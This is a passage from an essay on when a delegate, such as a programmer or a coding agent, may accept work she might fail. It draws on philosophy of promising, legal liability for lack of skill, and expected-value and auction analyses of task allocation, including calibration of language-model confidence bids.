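|---|---|---|
| Temptation | She may promise if she has good enough reasons to act | She may not promise if the doubt is serious, unless she can remove it |
| Circumstances | She should make her commitment conditional on their cooperation | She may promise if the promisee understands the risk |
| Lack of skill | She may promise only if the evidence supports success | It depends on whether the skill is within her control and whether her view of her ability is realistic |

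Catherine Rioux, in *Hope*, rejects a different part of the puzzle, the claim that a serious decision requires believing that one will succeed. Her example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise and decides to run a marathon. Betsy tries several training plans and hires an expensive coach. She is not confident that she will run the race, but she doesn't believe that she will fail. She hopes to run it, and this hope leads her to look for new methods and keeps her training. Rioux thinks that Betsy has made a fully serious decision without believing anything against the evidence.

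Hope is a better basis for decisions than for promises. Betsy doesn't owe it to anyone to run a marathon. A contractor who says he hopes to finish by Friday tells the firm something useful about his attitude but doesn't give it the assurance it wanted.

### From willpower to skill

A programmer who cannot read the language a payroll system is written in will not learn it by resolving to. She can keep trying until midnight on Friday and still fail. On Marušić's definition, finishing by Friday is not up to her, so she has to predict whether she will finish and give her record full weight. Kittle's partly paralysed patient Ron is in the same position and cannot promise to move his arm, however firm his resolve.

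The definition is strict, because success is not up to someone if she would keep trying and still fail in even one relevant situation. Few skilled workers could meet this standard for a difficult job. Most don't need to, because a worker who nearly always succeeds has good evidence that she will succeed this time. Marušić's argument makes a difference only for people who lack good evidence that they will succeed, and it helps them only if their success is in doubt because they might stop trying.

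Some skills lie in between, because a person can acquire them through effort before the deadline. The translator's Old Norse is too weak for the saga she has agreed to translate, but she could study. If the publisher wants the book in five years, and she can study every day with a good teacher, the most likely cause of failure is that she gives up studying, so her promise is much like the smoker's. If the publisher wants it in three weeks, no amount of study will be enough. If he wants it in a year, the outcome depends on how quickly she learns languages, which she can't decide. Studying for a month before agreeing would have given her some evidence about her pace.

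Liberman describes a driver who is new to city traffic and doubts that she can find her way around a crowded airport. Liberman counts this as doubt about oneself, so the driver should not simply promise to pick up a friend there. But a few practice runs before the flight might give her the skill and the evidence that she has it. Whether she makes those runs depends on her resolve. She can promise now to practise, and promise the lift once the practice has gone well.

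Liberman's general rule is that doubt about a physical or mental capability counts as doubt about oneself if the capability is within one's control, and as doubt about circumstances if it is not. Applied to skill, this oddly implies that a programmer who is slow because she never practises would have a doubt about herself, while one who is slow for lack of talent would have a doubt about circumstances, which Liberman treats more leniently. Liberman separately requires people to assess themselves realistically, which prevents the worst results by ruling out promises they have little chance of keeping, whatever the cause.

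The wording of a promise can also change whether success is up to the promisor. In the interview with Marshall, Marušić first gives running a marathon as an example of something not entirely up to the runner, and later asks the reader to suppose that it is. Both descriptions can be reasonable. A healthy adult with a year to train may be able to finish a marathon as long as she doesn't give up, but may be unable to finish in under three hours however much she persists. Deadlines have the same effect. A programmer who would eventually repair the payroll if she kept at it can truly say that repairing it is up to her, but it doesn't follow that repairing it by Friday is up to her.

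Willpower is partly a matter of technique. A smoker who avoids bars for a month is using a method, and someone who knows no such methods may sincerely resolve to quit and fail repeatedly. Liberman recommends such methods to people who doubt themselves, such as asking a colleague to check every day on a paper they have promised to finish. She also discusses Carmen Trutanich, who promised while running for Los Angeles City Attorney in 2008 not to seek higher office during his term. He pledged that if he broke his word, he would buy a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never bought the advertisement. Liberman suggests that he could have paid the newspaper in advance, with instructions to print the advertisement if he ran.

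An arrangement like that changes the evidence as well as the temptation. If a promisor has always worked alone and now has a colleague checking on her daily, she can't judge her chances by her old record alone. If the checks help enough, she may no longer be promising against the evidence, and Brinkerhoff could approve of her promise too.

A delegate who wants to apply Marušić's view to her own work faces a further difficulty. Before she may decide that she will succeed, she needs grounds for thinking that success depends only on whether she keeps trying. That is a claim about her ability, and she cannot make it true by resolving to do the task. The smoker's grounds are fairly good, because he knows how to refrain from lighting a cigarette. A programmer who thinks she would have finished her late jobs if she had really tried may be mistaken, and she may find it less painful to think herself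 lazy than incompetent. To find out, she has to check whether she stopped working on those jobs or kept working without making progress.

### Effort and skill in the payroll case

Suppose first that the programmer's four late jobs each needed about three days of work that she knew how to do, and that they were late because she put off starting them. If this week's repair is similar, finishing by Friday is up to her. On Marušić's view, she should treat her record as a warning about how hard it will be to start on time, and ask whether the job is worth clearing her week for. If it is and she resolves to do it, she may believe that she will finish and promise the firm that she will, even though an observer who knew only her record would give her a chance of about 60%. She should also turn down other work that might tempt her away.

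However, her reasons for promising are weaker than the smoker's, because another contractor can repair the payroll but nobody else can quit smoking for him. If the other contractor would finish on time nine times out of ten, the firm's urgent need is a reason for him to do the job, not for her to promise it. Liberman would tell her not to promise until she had dealt with her tendency to put work off, for instance by having the firm check her progress each evening.

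Now suppose she worked evenings and weekends on the four late jobs but got lost in unfamiliar code. She could work as hard this week and still miss the deadline, so finishing is not up to her. She has to go by the evidence, and her 60% record is below the 66% that Marušić thinks too low for outright belief. However determined she is, she must not promise a working payroll by Friday. She may promise to spend Monday reading the code and to tell the firm that evening whether she thinks she can repair it, since she can do both if she keeps trying.

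A real record is likely to include failures of both kinds. If she put off two of the late jobs and got lost in the other two, resolve could at best have raised her record from six in ten to eight in ten. She would still have to judge from the evidence whether an 80% chance was good enough, and Marušić gives no exact threshold. The coding agent could use the argument from effort only if it had something like resolve. Whether or not it does, failures caused by a lack of skill count against its "yes" as they do against hers.

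## The view that accepting skilled work guarantees the skill

So far, whether the programmer may accept the payroll job has depended on what she knows and how firmly she has resolved. Courts and professional bodies mostly ask whether she had the skill the job needed. If she lacked it, she is responsible for the consequences, even if she honestly believed she was competent. Similarly, Searle and Vanderveken would call the translator's promise defective whatever she believes about her Norse. Under the legal view, she may also owe the publisher compensation.

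### Lack of skill as fault

The Roman jurist Gaius wrote that lack of skill counts as fault (*imperitia culpae adnumeratur*). His statement survives in the Digest, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. The cases in the Digest show that the jurists applied this idea to people who took on skilled work, not to everyone who lacked a skill. Celsus, for example, held that a man who takes on a job pasturing calves, or mending or polishing something, must answer for damage he does through lack of skill, because he took the job as a craftsman.

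Gaius discussed a muleteer who lost control of his mules, which trampled a slave to death. He rejected both inexperience and weakness as excuses, because nobody should take on an activity if he knows or should know that his weakness could endanger others. By this reasoning, the muleteer was at fault for driving the mules at all, even if he did everything he could once they bolted.

Celsus and Gaius would disagree about a worker who had no way of discovering his own incompetence. Gaius's reasoning would excuse him, but Celsus's would not, because the worker still took the job as a craftsman. *Roma Hukukuna Göre Sorumluluk Ölçütleri İçerisinde Imperitia'nın Yeri* (2015), a Turkish study of the Digest texts, supports Celsus's stricter answer for hired work, concluding that people who presented themselves as experts were liable for lack of skill even if they had made every effort. Gaius's reasoning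 also appears in the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), where Chief Justice Gleeson wrote that taking on an activity without the skill to do it safely may itself be negligent.

### "It cannot be done" and "I cannot do it"

A delegate who fails to produce a promised result may plead that it was impossible. The law firm Hunton explains that American courts accept this plea only if it means "it cannot be done", not "I cannot do it". A translator who has agreed to translate a Norse saga is excused if the only manuscript burns before anyone has copied it, because nobody can then translate it. But if her Norse is too weak, she has broken her contract, because other people can still translate the saga.

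The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, leads to the same answer. Section 261 releases a party when a later event makes performance impracticable, if the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would happen. The translator's Norse was already weak when she signed, so it does not count as a later event. The section's comments add that people generally bear the risk of their own inability to perform.

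An older treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Impossibility Part 20*, suggests an exception for work that only one person can do. If the wedding pianist falls ill, he may have an excuse because the couple hired him for his own playing, whereas a builder can usually send someone else. The exception does not cover a pianist who was never good enough to play the prelude.

Courts have also held people to promised results after misfortunes that were not their fault. vLex's *Defining the Obligation to Perform* describes an American case, School District v. Dauchy, in which lightning burned down a nearly finished schoolhouse. The builder refused to rebuild it even when the district offered him more time. The court ruled against him because he had promised the building without qualification. Later courts became more lenient about such events, but not about a party's own lack of ability.

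The traditional justification for holding someone to a promise she cannot keep, which Open Casebook repeats, is that she can always pay damages instead. Kittle's patient Ron cannot reliably move his arm, but he could compensate someone who had relied on his promise to move it. A promise of a result is then partly insurance, which a promisor can offer without knowing that she will succeed. Under Beddor's norm, she still should not promise the result, however easily she could pay.

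### Promising a result and promising reasonable skill

According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Fault*, the medieval Jewish jurist Maimonides ruled that a carpenter who receives timber for a chair and makes a bad one must pay for a good one. The carpenter had agreed to make a chair, so how hard he had worked made no difference.

Doctors and lawyers usually promise less, because even the best of them lose patients and cases. An American court, in a judgment on the Syfert website, quoted a classic statement that such a person promises that he has the learning and skill ordinary in his profession and will use them with ordinary care. A surgeon who operates competently has kept this promise even if the patient dies. Being careful is not enough to keep it if the surgeon lacks ordinary skill.

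A delegate can therefore guarantee her skill while the outcome remains in doubt. Suppose a surgeon estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving a difficult operation. She can know that she will operate competently without knowing that he will live, so the knowledge norm would let her promise competent surgery but not his survival.

American law sets a similar standard for agents, whom the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines as those who agree to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. (This legal sense of "agent" is separate from AI agents.) Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skills must perform as well as people who normally have them. A bookkeeper who tells a client that she is a tax expert must meet the standard of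 a tax expert, even if her claim was an honest mistake.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.1* (2022) requires a lawyer to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary for the representation". The comments on the rule, reproduced in the Kansas Courts' *1.1 Competence*, let her accept a case before she is competent to handle it if reasonable preparation would make her so. The D.C. Bar's version adds that study can be enough even in a wholly novel field, and that she may instead bring in a lawyer who already knows the field.

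The Texas rule, in the University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 1.01 Competent and Diligent Representation*, discourages lawyers from accepting work that they are not and will not be prepared to do competently. A lawyer who lacks the skill now may therefore accept the work if she will have the skill by the time the client needs it. She still has to predict how fast she will learn, as the translator did when the publisher gave her a year.

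### Why the delegate should bear the risk

The delegate is usually in the best position to know whether she has the skill. The programmer remembers her four late jobs, which the firm has never heard of. People often hire someone because they cannot do the work themselves, which also makes it hard for them to judge who can. Patients may not even choose who treats them, as Lord Justice Jackson pointed out in the Court of Appeal case *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017).

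Liability also gives a delegate a reason to check before accepting a task whether she can do it. Suppose the programmer earns £3,000 if she finishes on time and nothing if she is late. The payroll code is equally likely to be a kind she knows, which gives her a 90% chance of finishing on time, or a kind she doesn't, which gives her a 30% chance. Her overall chance is 60%. She could find out which kind it is by spending a morning reading the code, which would cost her £200.

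If she owes nothing for being late, she can expect to earn £2,700 on familiar code and £900 on unfamiliar code. She will take the job either way, so she gains nothing by reading the code first. If she must pay the firm £5,000 for being late, and her probability of finishing on time is *p*, her expected gain is 3,000*p* − 5,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 62.5%. She can then expect to gain £2,200 on familiar code and lose £2,600 on unfamiliar code. If she accepts without looking, she can expect to lose £200. If she reads the code first and accepts only when it is familiar, she can expect to gain £900 after subtracting the cost of the morning. The firm also benefits, because when she declines, it can still hire the other contractor.

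This argument assumes that she can judge her chances once she has read the code. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of finishing on time whatever the code looks like, she will accept anyway, and liability will only determine who pays. The penalty must also be proportionate. If being late cost her £30,000, she would expect to lose £300 even on familiar code, and would decline a job that she had a 90% chance of finishing on time.

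### Learner drivers and junior doctors

Everyone lacks skill at first, so a guarantee of skill might seem to prevent beginners from starting. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). Mr Nettleship was teaching a friend, Mrs Weston, to drive, and had checked that her insurance covered passengers. According to e-lawresources' *Nettleship v Weston*, she panicked after a bend, failed to straighten the wheel and hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee.

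The judges held the learner to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Doing her "incompetent best", in Lord Denning's phrase, was no defence. Her instructor knew that she was a learner, but the judges held that knowing about a risk does not amount to agreeing to give up any claim. His question about insurance suggests that he had not agreed to that. However, he recovered only half his damages, as vLex's *Hinkson v Holder* notes.

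From 1986, Australian judges applied a more lenient rule, under which a learner owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned this rule in *Imbree*, a case in which a 16-year-old without a learner's permit swerved to avoid a piece of tyre on a gravel road and overturned the car. The crash left the supervising passenger tetraplegic. The trial judge assessed his damages at more than $9.5 million, then reduced them by 30% for his own share of the fault. Chief Justice Gleeson observed that four judges in the lower courts had applied the beginner's standard to the accident and reached four different results. They had no clear way to separate mistakes caused by inexperience from those caused by carelessness, as the standard required.

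In *Nettleship*, Lord Justice Megaw compared the learner with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor, according to the University of Cambridge's *Video Three Exploration*. English courts had once been more lenient with inexperienced people. In 1959 the BMJ reported a case in which the Lord Chancellor asked whether a house surgeon had shown the care and skill of "a comparative beginner".

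The Court of Appeal took a stricter line in Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986). A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor misread the baby's oxygen level. PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988* recounts that he asked a senior registrar to check his work, and that the registrar missed the error and later repeated it. Most of the judges held that a hospital doctor must show the skill appropriate to the post he fills, however new he is to it. But they did not find the junior doctor negligent, because he had asked for help. The registrar was negligent, and the hospital was liable for him. (The hospital won a further appeal, but as Levy, in *Wilsher revisited*, notes, that decision turned on causation.)

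*FB* shows how the standard depends on the task. A junior doctor saw a feverish baby and sent her home without finding out that the parents had come because the baby's eyes had been rolling. The baby had a serious infection and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge thought that only a more experienced doctor would have discovered why the parents had come, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because taking a patient's history is a basic skill at every level. The doctor had also missed subtle signs of illness when examining the baby. The trial judge excused this because spotting them took a senior doctor's experience, and the appeal judges did not overturn that finding.

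The strict standard is hard on learners, but as the UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017) points out, a lower one would be unfair to the people they might injure. In practice, beginners still start work because others share the risk. Drivers have insurance, and junior doctors have seniors to consult and a hospital that pays for their mistakes. A freelance programmer has to arrange her own protection, for instance by buying insurance or paying an experienced colleague to check her work.

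### Emergencies

A guarantee of skill would do harm if it stopped people from helping when nobody better was available. The comments on the lawyers' rule therefore let a lawyer advise in an emergency without the usual skill, if it is impractical to refer the client or consult another lawyer. She should do only what is reasonably necessary, because hasty action can harm the client. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* also lists circumstances to consider, including whether she reasonably judged that the client needed help at once.

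The Law for Lawyers Today's *Lawyering 911 giving legal advice in an emergency* (2016) compares this exception with "Good Samaritan" laws, which protect people who give aid in emergencies. The Ohio Supreme Court had just ruled that the state's law protects anyone who gives aid at the scene, not only health workers. In an emergency, unskilled help may be the only help available, whereas the firm with the broken payroll has another contractor available.

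### Owing a remedy without deserving blame

Suppose the translator took a Norse examination before accepting the saga, and the examiner passed her by mistake. She had good reason to think herself competent, but she cannot translate the book. The publisher can fairly ask for its advance back, but it has little reason to resent her. She would deserve blame if she had ignored signs that her Norse was poor. If she had known it was poor and taken the money anyway, her promise might have been fraudulent.

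Judges distinguish legal liability from moral fault. Lord Denning said in *Nettleship* that the learner was legally liable but not morally at fault. Chief Justice Gleeson noted that a negligent person must pay for all the harm she causes, however slight her moral fault. In *FB*, Lord Justice Jackson told junior doctors that even good and conscientious doctors sometimes fall short, and that this was no reason to give up medicine.

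Liberman's standard is that a promisor must blamelessly believe she can do what she promises. This is compatible with the view because her standard concerns whether the promise was morally permissible, while the legal standard concerns who bears the loss if the promise isn't kept. The examined translator could meet Liberman's standard and still owe the publisher money.

The separation is less clear in practice. A finding of negligence can damage a doctor's reputation and cost the hospital money, and Gaius's word, *culpa*, means fault. Courts sometimes soften the verdict by calling a mistake a mere "error of judgment". Gregson, in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, reports that the House of Lords criticised the phrase as uninformative because an error of judgment may or may not be negligent.

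### Skill and liability in the payroll case

What the programmer would owe the firm for missing Friday depends on what she promised and why she was late.

| What she promised | A competent programmer would also have been late | She lacked ordinary skill | She put the work off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working payroll by Friday | Owes a remedy, unless the firm caused the delay | Owes a remedy | Owes a remedy |
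| Ordinary skill and care | Owes nothing | Owes a remedy | Owes a remedy |
| Only her best effort, after admitting her inexperience | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes a remedy |

If she promises a working payroll, her record affects how likely she is to fail, but she would owe compensation for a failure whatever her record. She could accept with a 60% chance of success if she were willing to cover the firm's losses, though compensation next month would come too late to pay the firm's staff on Friday.

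If she promises ordinary skill, she needs to know how other programmers do on such jobs. If competent programmers also finish only six in ten on time, her record is no sign of incompetence and she may accept. If they finish nine in ten, her record is a serious warning, because someone with that true success rate would finish six or fewer out of ten only about 1.3% of the time. She should then accept only if she can learn what she needs before Friday or bring in someone who already knows it. The firm may be entitled to more than ordinary skill if it chose her for an impressive CV, a possibility the Court of Appeal left open for contracts.

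The coding agent has no money to pay damages, so any guarantee would have to come from a company that supplies or runs it, much as a company may have to answer for what its chatbot tells customers.

On this view, the programmer need not tell the firm about her four late jobs if she promises ordinary skill and has it. But the firm would surely want to know about them before turning the other contractor away.

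## The view that one may accept if one states the odds

On the fourth view, the programmer may accept the payroll job if she tells the firm how likely she is to finish it and lets the firm decide. She guarantees only an honest estimate and a real effort. People often accept tasks this way by saying "I'll try".

### Promising to try

Marušić objected that a smoker who promises to try to quit has promised either something as hard as quitting or almost nothing. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef discuss his example of a woman who considers promising to wait for her partner, who is leaving to fight in a war. She faces the same dilemma if she adds a condition. If she promises to wait unless she hears that he has died, she may still give in to temptation, and if she promises to wait unless she meets someone else, she has hardly committed herself. Marušić thinks "I'll try to wait" only leaves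 the condition vague.

D'Cruz and Kalef reply that when we promise to try, we warn the other person that failure is a real possibility, so that they can plan for it. They describe an Olympic luger whose young daughter begs her to promise a gold medal. The luger says she can't promise to win but promises to try. She is fully committed to winning, but she knows that effort alone can't guarantee a medal, and she doesn't want to break a promise to her daughter.

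A promise to try can also be reasonable when the promisor's own resolve is in doubt. Suppose a piano teacher demands that his student promise to practise three hours a day until a recital. She may have a chemistry exam to revise for, or find after two hours that she is no longer improving, and she cannot list every such exception in advance. D'Cruz and Kalef think she may instead promise to try, because she is entitled to decide how much of her limited willpower to devote to the piano.

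The soldier might still want more than a promise to try. A plain promise to wait may strengthen his partner's resolve, because if she broke it through weakness, she could not excuse herself by saying she had tried her best. By making it, she would also tell him that she believes she can wait. D'Cruz and Kalef, like Brinkerhoff, would let her promise outright to wait only if she had a plan or evidence that outweighed the poor record of couples in general.

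The stock example of a bad record is Professor Procrastinate, who habitually misses deadlines and is considering whether to promise to write a review. Marušić would let him promise if he had taken his record seriously and planned in a way that made success credible, even if the evidence as a whole still counted against it. D'Cruz and Kalef think this standard is too low. If the review never came, an editor who had made no other plans could justly rebuke him after learning of his record.

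Even an honest "I'll try" can sound unreliable. If a friend promises only to try to meet you at the station at five, you may prefer to take a taxi. D'Cruz and Kalef explain that an earthquake would excuse your friend whether she had promised to come or only to try, so she can't have added "try" to allow for earthquakes. You infer that she has a more likely problem in mind, such as a car that often fails to start.

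This inference makes the warning useful, but the warning is imprecise. "I'll try" could mean a one-in-ten chance of failure or an even chance. The programmer tells the firm more by saying that she has finished six of ten similar jobs on time.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in a 2020 blog post also called *Promising to Try*, considers what someone owes after promising to try. A man promises to try to email a paper tonight. He presses "send", but a temporary fault stops the message, and his software gives him the option to send it now. He clicks "No" because he has already tried. Pruss thinks this is obviously wrong. On his account, the man has the same reason to send the paper as if he had promised to send it. But he has not assured anyone that it will arrive, and he owes an apology or compensation only if he fails to make a reasonable effort.

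A conditional promise can commit the promisor to less than a promise to try. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman points out that someone who promises a picnic if the sun shines owes nothing on a cloudy day, not even an apology. If the programmer promised to repair the payroll unless the code was unfamiliar, she could stop as soon as she found that it was, whereas a promise to try would require her to keep working.

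### How likely is likely enough?

The firm needs to know what chance of success would make the programmer worth hiring, and she needs to know when to decline without being asked. Let *G* be how much better off the firm is if she accepts and succeeds than if she declines, and let *L* be how much worse off it is if she accepts and fails. If her chance of success is *p*, the firm's average gain from her acceptance is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

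Suppose *G* is 100 and *L* is 200. The threshold is 200/300, or about 0.67. If her true chance of success is 0.6 and she accepts, the firm gains 60 on average from her successes and loses 80 from her failures, for a net loss of 20. But if she believes her chance is 0.8, she expects the firm to gain 40. She would accept in good faith, and a firm that trusted her estimate would agree.

*G* and *L* both depend on the other contractor, because they compare the firm's outcome if the programmer accepts with its expected outcome if she declines. Suppose that a payroll that works on Friday is worth 300 more to the firm than one that doesn't, and that both candidates charge the same. If the contractor has a two-in-three chance of success, hiring him is worth 200 more than certain failure. The programmer's success would be worth 100 more than hiring him, so *G* is 100, and her failure would be worth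 200 less, so *L* is 200. Her threshold is therefore his chance of success. If his chance were one in three, *G* would be 200 and *L* would be 100, and she should accept even though her own chance had not changed. This explains why the lawyers' rules are more permissive in emergencies, when the alternative may be no help at all.

The rule is based on the firm's interests, which can differ from the programmer's. With the fee and the penalty in the last section, she could expect to make money if her chance of success was above 62.5%. At 65%, she would expect to profit from a job that the firm should give to the other contractor. The view requires her to state her odds because in such cases she has a reason to keep quiet about them.

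Liberman asks for more care as the stakes rise, and she considers how far the promisee relies on the promise, what costs he has already incurred, and whether he has already done his part of a bargain. The acceptance rule supports this only when these factors make failure worse relative to success. If *L* rises to 900 while *G* stays at 100, the threshold rises to 0.9, but if *L* and *G* both double, the threshold stays the same.

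### Trials, checkpoints and handing work back

So far the programmer has had to give a final answer on Monday, but she may be able to read the code first. As before, the code is equally likely to be familiar (a 90% chance of success) or unfamiliar (30%). If she accepts, the firm gains 70 on average when the code is familiar and loses 110 on average when it isn't. If she spends the morning reading the code and accepts only if it is familiar, the firm gains 35 on average. If the delay costs the firm 5, it is still 30 better off on average than if she had declined at once.

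Even an unreliable trial can help. Suppose that her reading misleads her one time in five, whichever kind of code it is. When the code looks familiar, her chance of success is 78%, and the firm can expect to gain 34 if she accepts. The code looks familiar half the time, so the average gain is 17, or 12 after subtracting the cost of the delay.

She could also accept on Monday and agree to hand the job back on Wednesday if it is going badly. The other contractor would then have two days to repair the payroll, and the firm might lose only 50 instead of 200. If Wednesday's check caught every repair that was going to fail, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one third. If it caught half of them, a failure would cost the firm 125 on average. Her true chance of success is 0.6, so accepting would be worthwhile if the check caught more than a third of the failures and never stopped a repair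 that would have worked.

| Arrangement, with a true chance of 0.6 | Firm's average gain compared with her declining |
|---|---|
| She accepts on Monday with no check | −20 |
| She reads the code first and judges it correctly | 30 |
| She reads the code first and is misled one time in five | 12 |
| She hands back every failing job on Wednesday | 40 |
| She hands back half the failing jobs on Wednesday | 10 |

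These gains depend on the other contractor still being free and on who judges whether the work is going well. A programmer who was too confident on Monday may still be too confident on Wednesday, and keep a job she should hand back. It is safer to agree on a test in advance, such as producing correct payslips for one department by Wednesday evening.

### When the most confident delegate gets the job

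Delegators often ask several candidates and choose the one who seems most likely to succeed. For decades, computer scientists have used this approach to share work among machines. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes a network in which a computer announces a task to the others. Idle computers that assess themselves as suited to the task submit bids, and the announcing computer awards a contract to one or more bidders. In his main example, the network maps vehicle traffic over a large area. An announcement might specify computers with sensors in a particular area, and each bid lists the bidder's position and sensors.

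Each computer in this system assesses itself only by checking facts such as which sensors it has, and its bids contain no probabilities of success. Smith's protocol allows more informative answers than "I'll try". A computer can reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it gives the task a low priority. If all are busy, the delegator can wait, and if all are ineligible, it can relax its requirements. A bidder can also list what it would need for the work, much as the programmer might ask for passwords. Bids are binding, but if a contractor fails, the delegator can announce the task again.

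An agent built on a language model cannot learn from a list of its equipment whether it will succeed in repairing a payroll. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of Smith's scheme in which each agent estimates how well it could do the task and includes a confidence score in its bid. According to the handbook, agents often overestimate their abilities, so their bids should also include their past success rates on similar tasks.

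A delegator who hires the most confident bidder may overestimate its chance of success, even if the bidders are not overconfident on average. Suppose that five agents each have a 0.5 chance of repairing the payroll, and that they report chances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their reports average 0.5, which is correct, but the firm hires the agent that reported 0.7 and so overstated its chance by 0.2. Since 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.67, the firm expects to gain 10 from hiring this agent, but it will lose 50 on average.

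All five agents may have reported their honest estimates, as this view asks. The error arises because the firm chooses the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler show that this is a general problem for people who compare estimates and choose the best. The problem gets worse with more equally good candidates. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.085 on average, and the highest of ten by about 0.15.

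The problem is smaller when the candidates really differ, since a much better candidate will usually rank first anyway. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some incorrect simulation results, but the corrected figures still show less disappointment when the options' true values differ more.

The firm can correct for the problem by moving each report towards the average, and moving it further when more of the variation is error. If it knows all five agents are equally good, it should treat the report of 0.7 as 0.5. If half of the variance reflects real differences in ability, it should treat the report as 0.6, which is still below the threshold. The agent that reported 0.7 can't easily make this correction itself, because it may not know what the others reported.

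Auctions between language models show how much such corrections can matter. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, paired two models on each of five benchmarks and auctioned the steps of each problem between them. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the step went to the model with the higher rating after an adjustment for cost. Without correction of these ratings, the auction did worse than the better model alone on four of the five benchmarks. On a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 49.3%.

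They then corrected the ratings using data on how often each model had been right at a given level of confidence. With this correction, the auction beat the better single model on all five benchmarks and reached 55.3% on the visual mathematics problems. The gain on scientific programming was only 0.2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suggest it was small because they had derived the correction from competitive programming, a different kind of work. A delegator who uses a candidate's record to adjust the candidate's odds faces the same difficulty if the earlier jobs were of another kind.

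Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, calculated the lowest price at which a model should agree to fix a software fault, given its stated chance of success, *p*. If the attempt costs *c* and failure brings a penalty *L*, the model breaks even at a price of (*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*)/*p*, payable only on success. This is the acceptance rule from the bidder's side. If the price is 100, the penalty is 200 and the attempt costs nothing, the bidder breaks even if its chance of success is two thirds.

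With the $2 penalty, a model that estimates a 93% chance of success can bid about 15 cents plus its costs, while one that estimates 63% has to bid about $1.16 plus costs. These were roughly the average estimates of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, although each solved 80.6% of the 93 tasks. In simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a randomly chosen maximum price of up to a dollar. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, so underconfidence can lose a capable delegate nearly all of its work.

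Fradkin and Krishnan also had six models compete directly for 50 tasks. In one run, the models solved 23 tasks when bids decided who did the work and 27 when another language model assigned it. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weak result mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and took work that other models would have done better. When each model received a summary of its own record before bidding, the total rose to 28. The increase is only suggestive, because an earlier run of the auction without summaries had reached 29.

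Bidders may also exaggerate deliberately. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) gives the example of a company that has to get its contractors to reveal what they know about their own costs and chances of success. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) looks for payment rules under which agents do best by reporting their true chances.

Suppose, for example, that success is worth 300 to the firm, that the work costs the bidders nothing, and that the second-best bidder reports a chance of 0.5. Under such a rule, the firm pays the winner 150 if she succeeds and charges her 150 if she fails. She can expect to profit only if her true chance is above 0.5, so she has no reason to exaggerate to win. But the rule doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A bidder who believes her chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.4 will report 0.7, and can expect to lose money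 if she wins.

### Odds that are wrong or ignored

A delegator who hears only a number cannot tell how good the evidence for it is. If the programmer says only "60%", the firm may think that she knows her chances precisely, but ten jobs are too few to show whether she is above the firm's threshold. She should also say that the figure comes from ten jobs and explain why four were late. The firm may know that the same problem won't arise this week, for instance because its passwords will be ready by noon.

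Delegators may also hear the odds and ignore them. The luger's daughter may tell her friends that her mother is going to win. A manager who is told "probably by Friday" may write only "Friday" in his calendar. The programmer can reduce this risk by asking what the firm will do if she is late. If the firm has no answer, it has not yet changed its plans to account for the odds.

Liberman discusses a similar difficulty with election promises. In some countries, voters may take for granted that a candidate will need other politicians' cooperation to carry out her plans, so she need not say so. Where voters don't assume this, she has to state the uncertainty to avoid deceiving them, but Liberman notes that candidates tend not to. How explicit a delegate must be therefore depends on what the delegator already understands. A software firm probably knows that repairs often run late, but a small charity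 hiring its first programmer may not.

### Who bears the risk

Hedging can also be a way to avoid responsibility. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a small deposit from a customer on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. This suggests that something might prevent him from holding it, when he only has to turn down other buyers. D'Cruz and Kalef call his promise dishonest. It also gives the customer almost no assurance in return for her deposit.

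Marušić's objection to promising to "try to be faithful" applies to the salesman too. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) adds that such promises sometimes place undue burdens on the other person. If the programmer was late on four jobs because she put them off, she is open to the same criticism. By telling the firm it has a 60% chance of a working payroll, she would be asking it to protect itself against her own choices.

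Even if the programmer states the odds honestly, the loss may fall on someone who did not freely accept the risk. If she charges her full fee whether or not she succeeds, the firm bears the whole cost of failure. A large firm may be able to afford this and may have knowingly agreed to it, but its employees, who may go unpaid on Friday, have not. A firm with no other contractor available hasn't really chosen the risk either. In these cases stating the odds is not enough, and the programmer should offer to share the loss, for instance by charging less if she is late.

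The delegate is sometimes the weaker party. The piano teacher has more power than his student, and D'Cruz and Kalef think she may resist if he tries to extract an unconditional promise. A beginner with no savings may be unable to guarantee a result to a large company. If she could not hedge, she would have to turn down the work or take on a risk that the company could bear more easily.

### When only a plain yes will do

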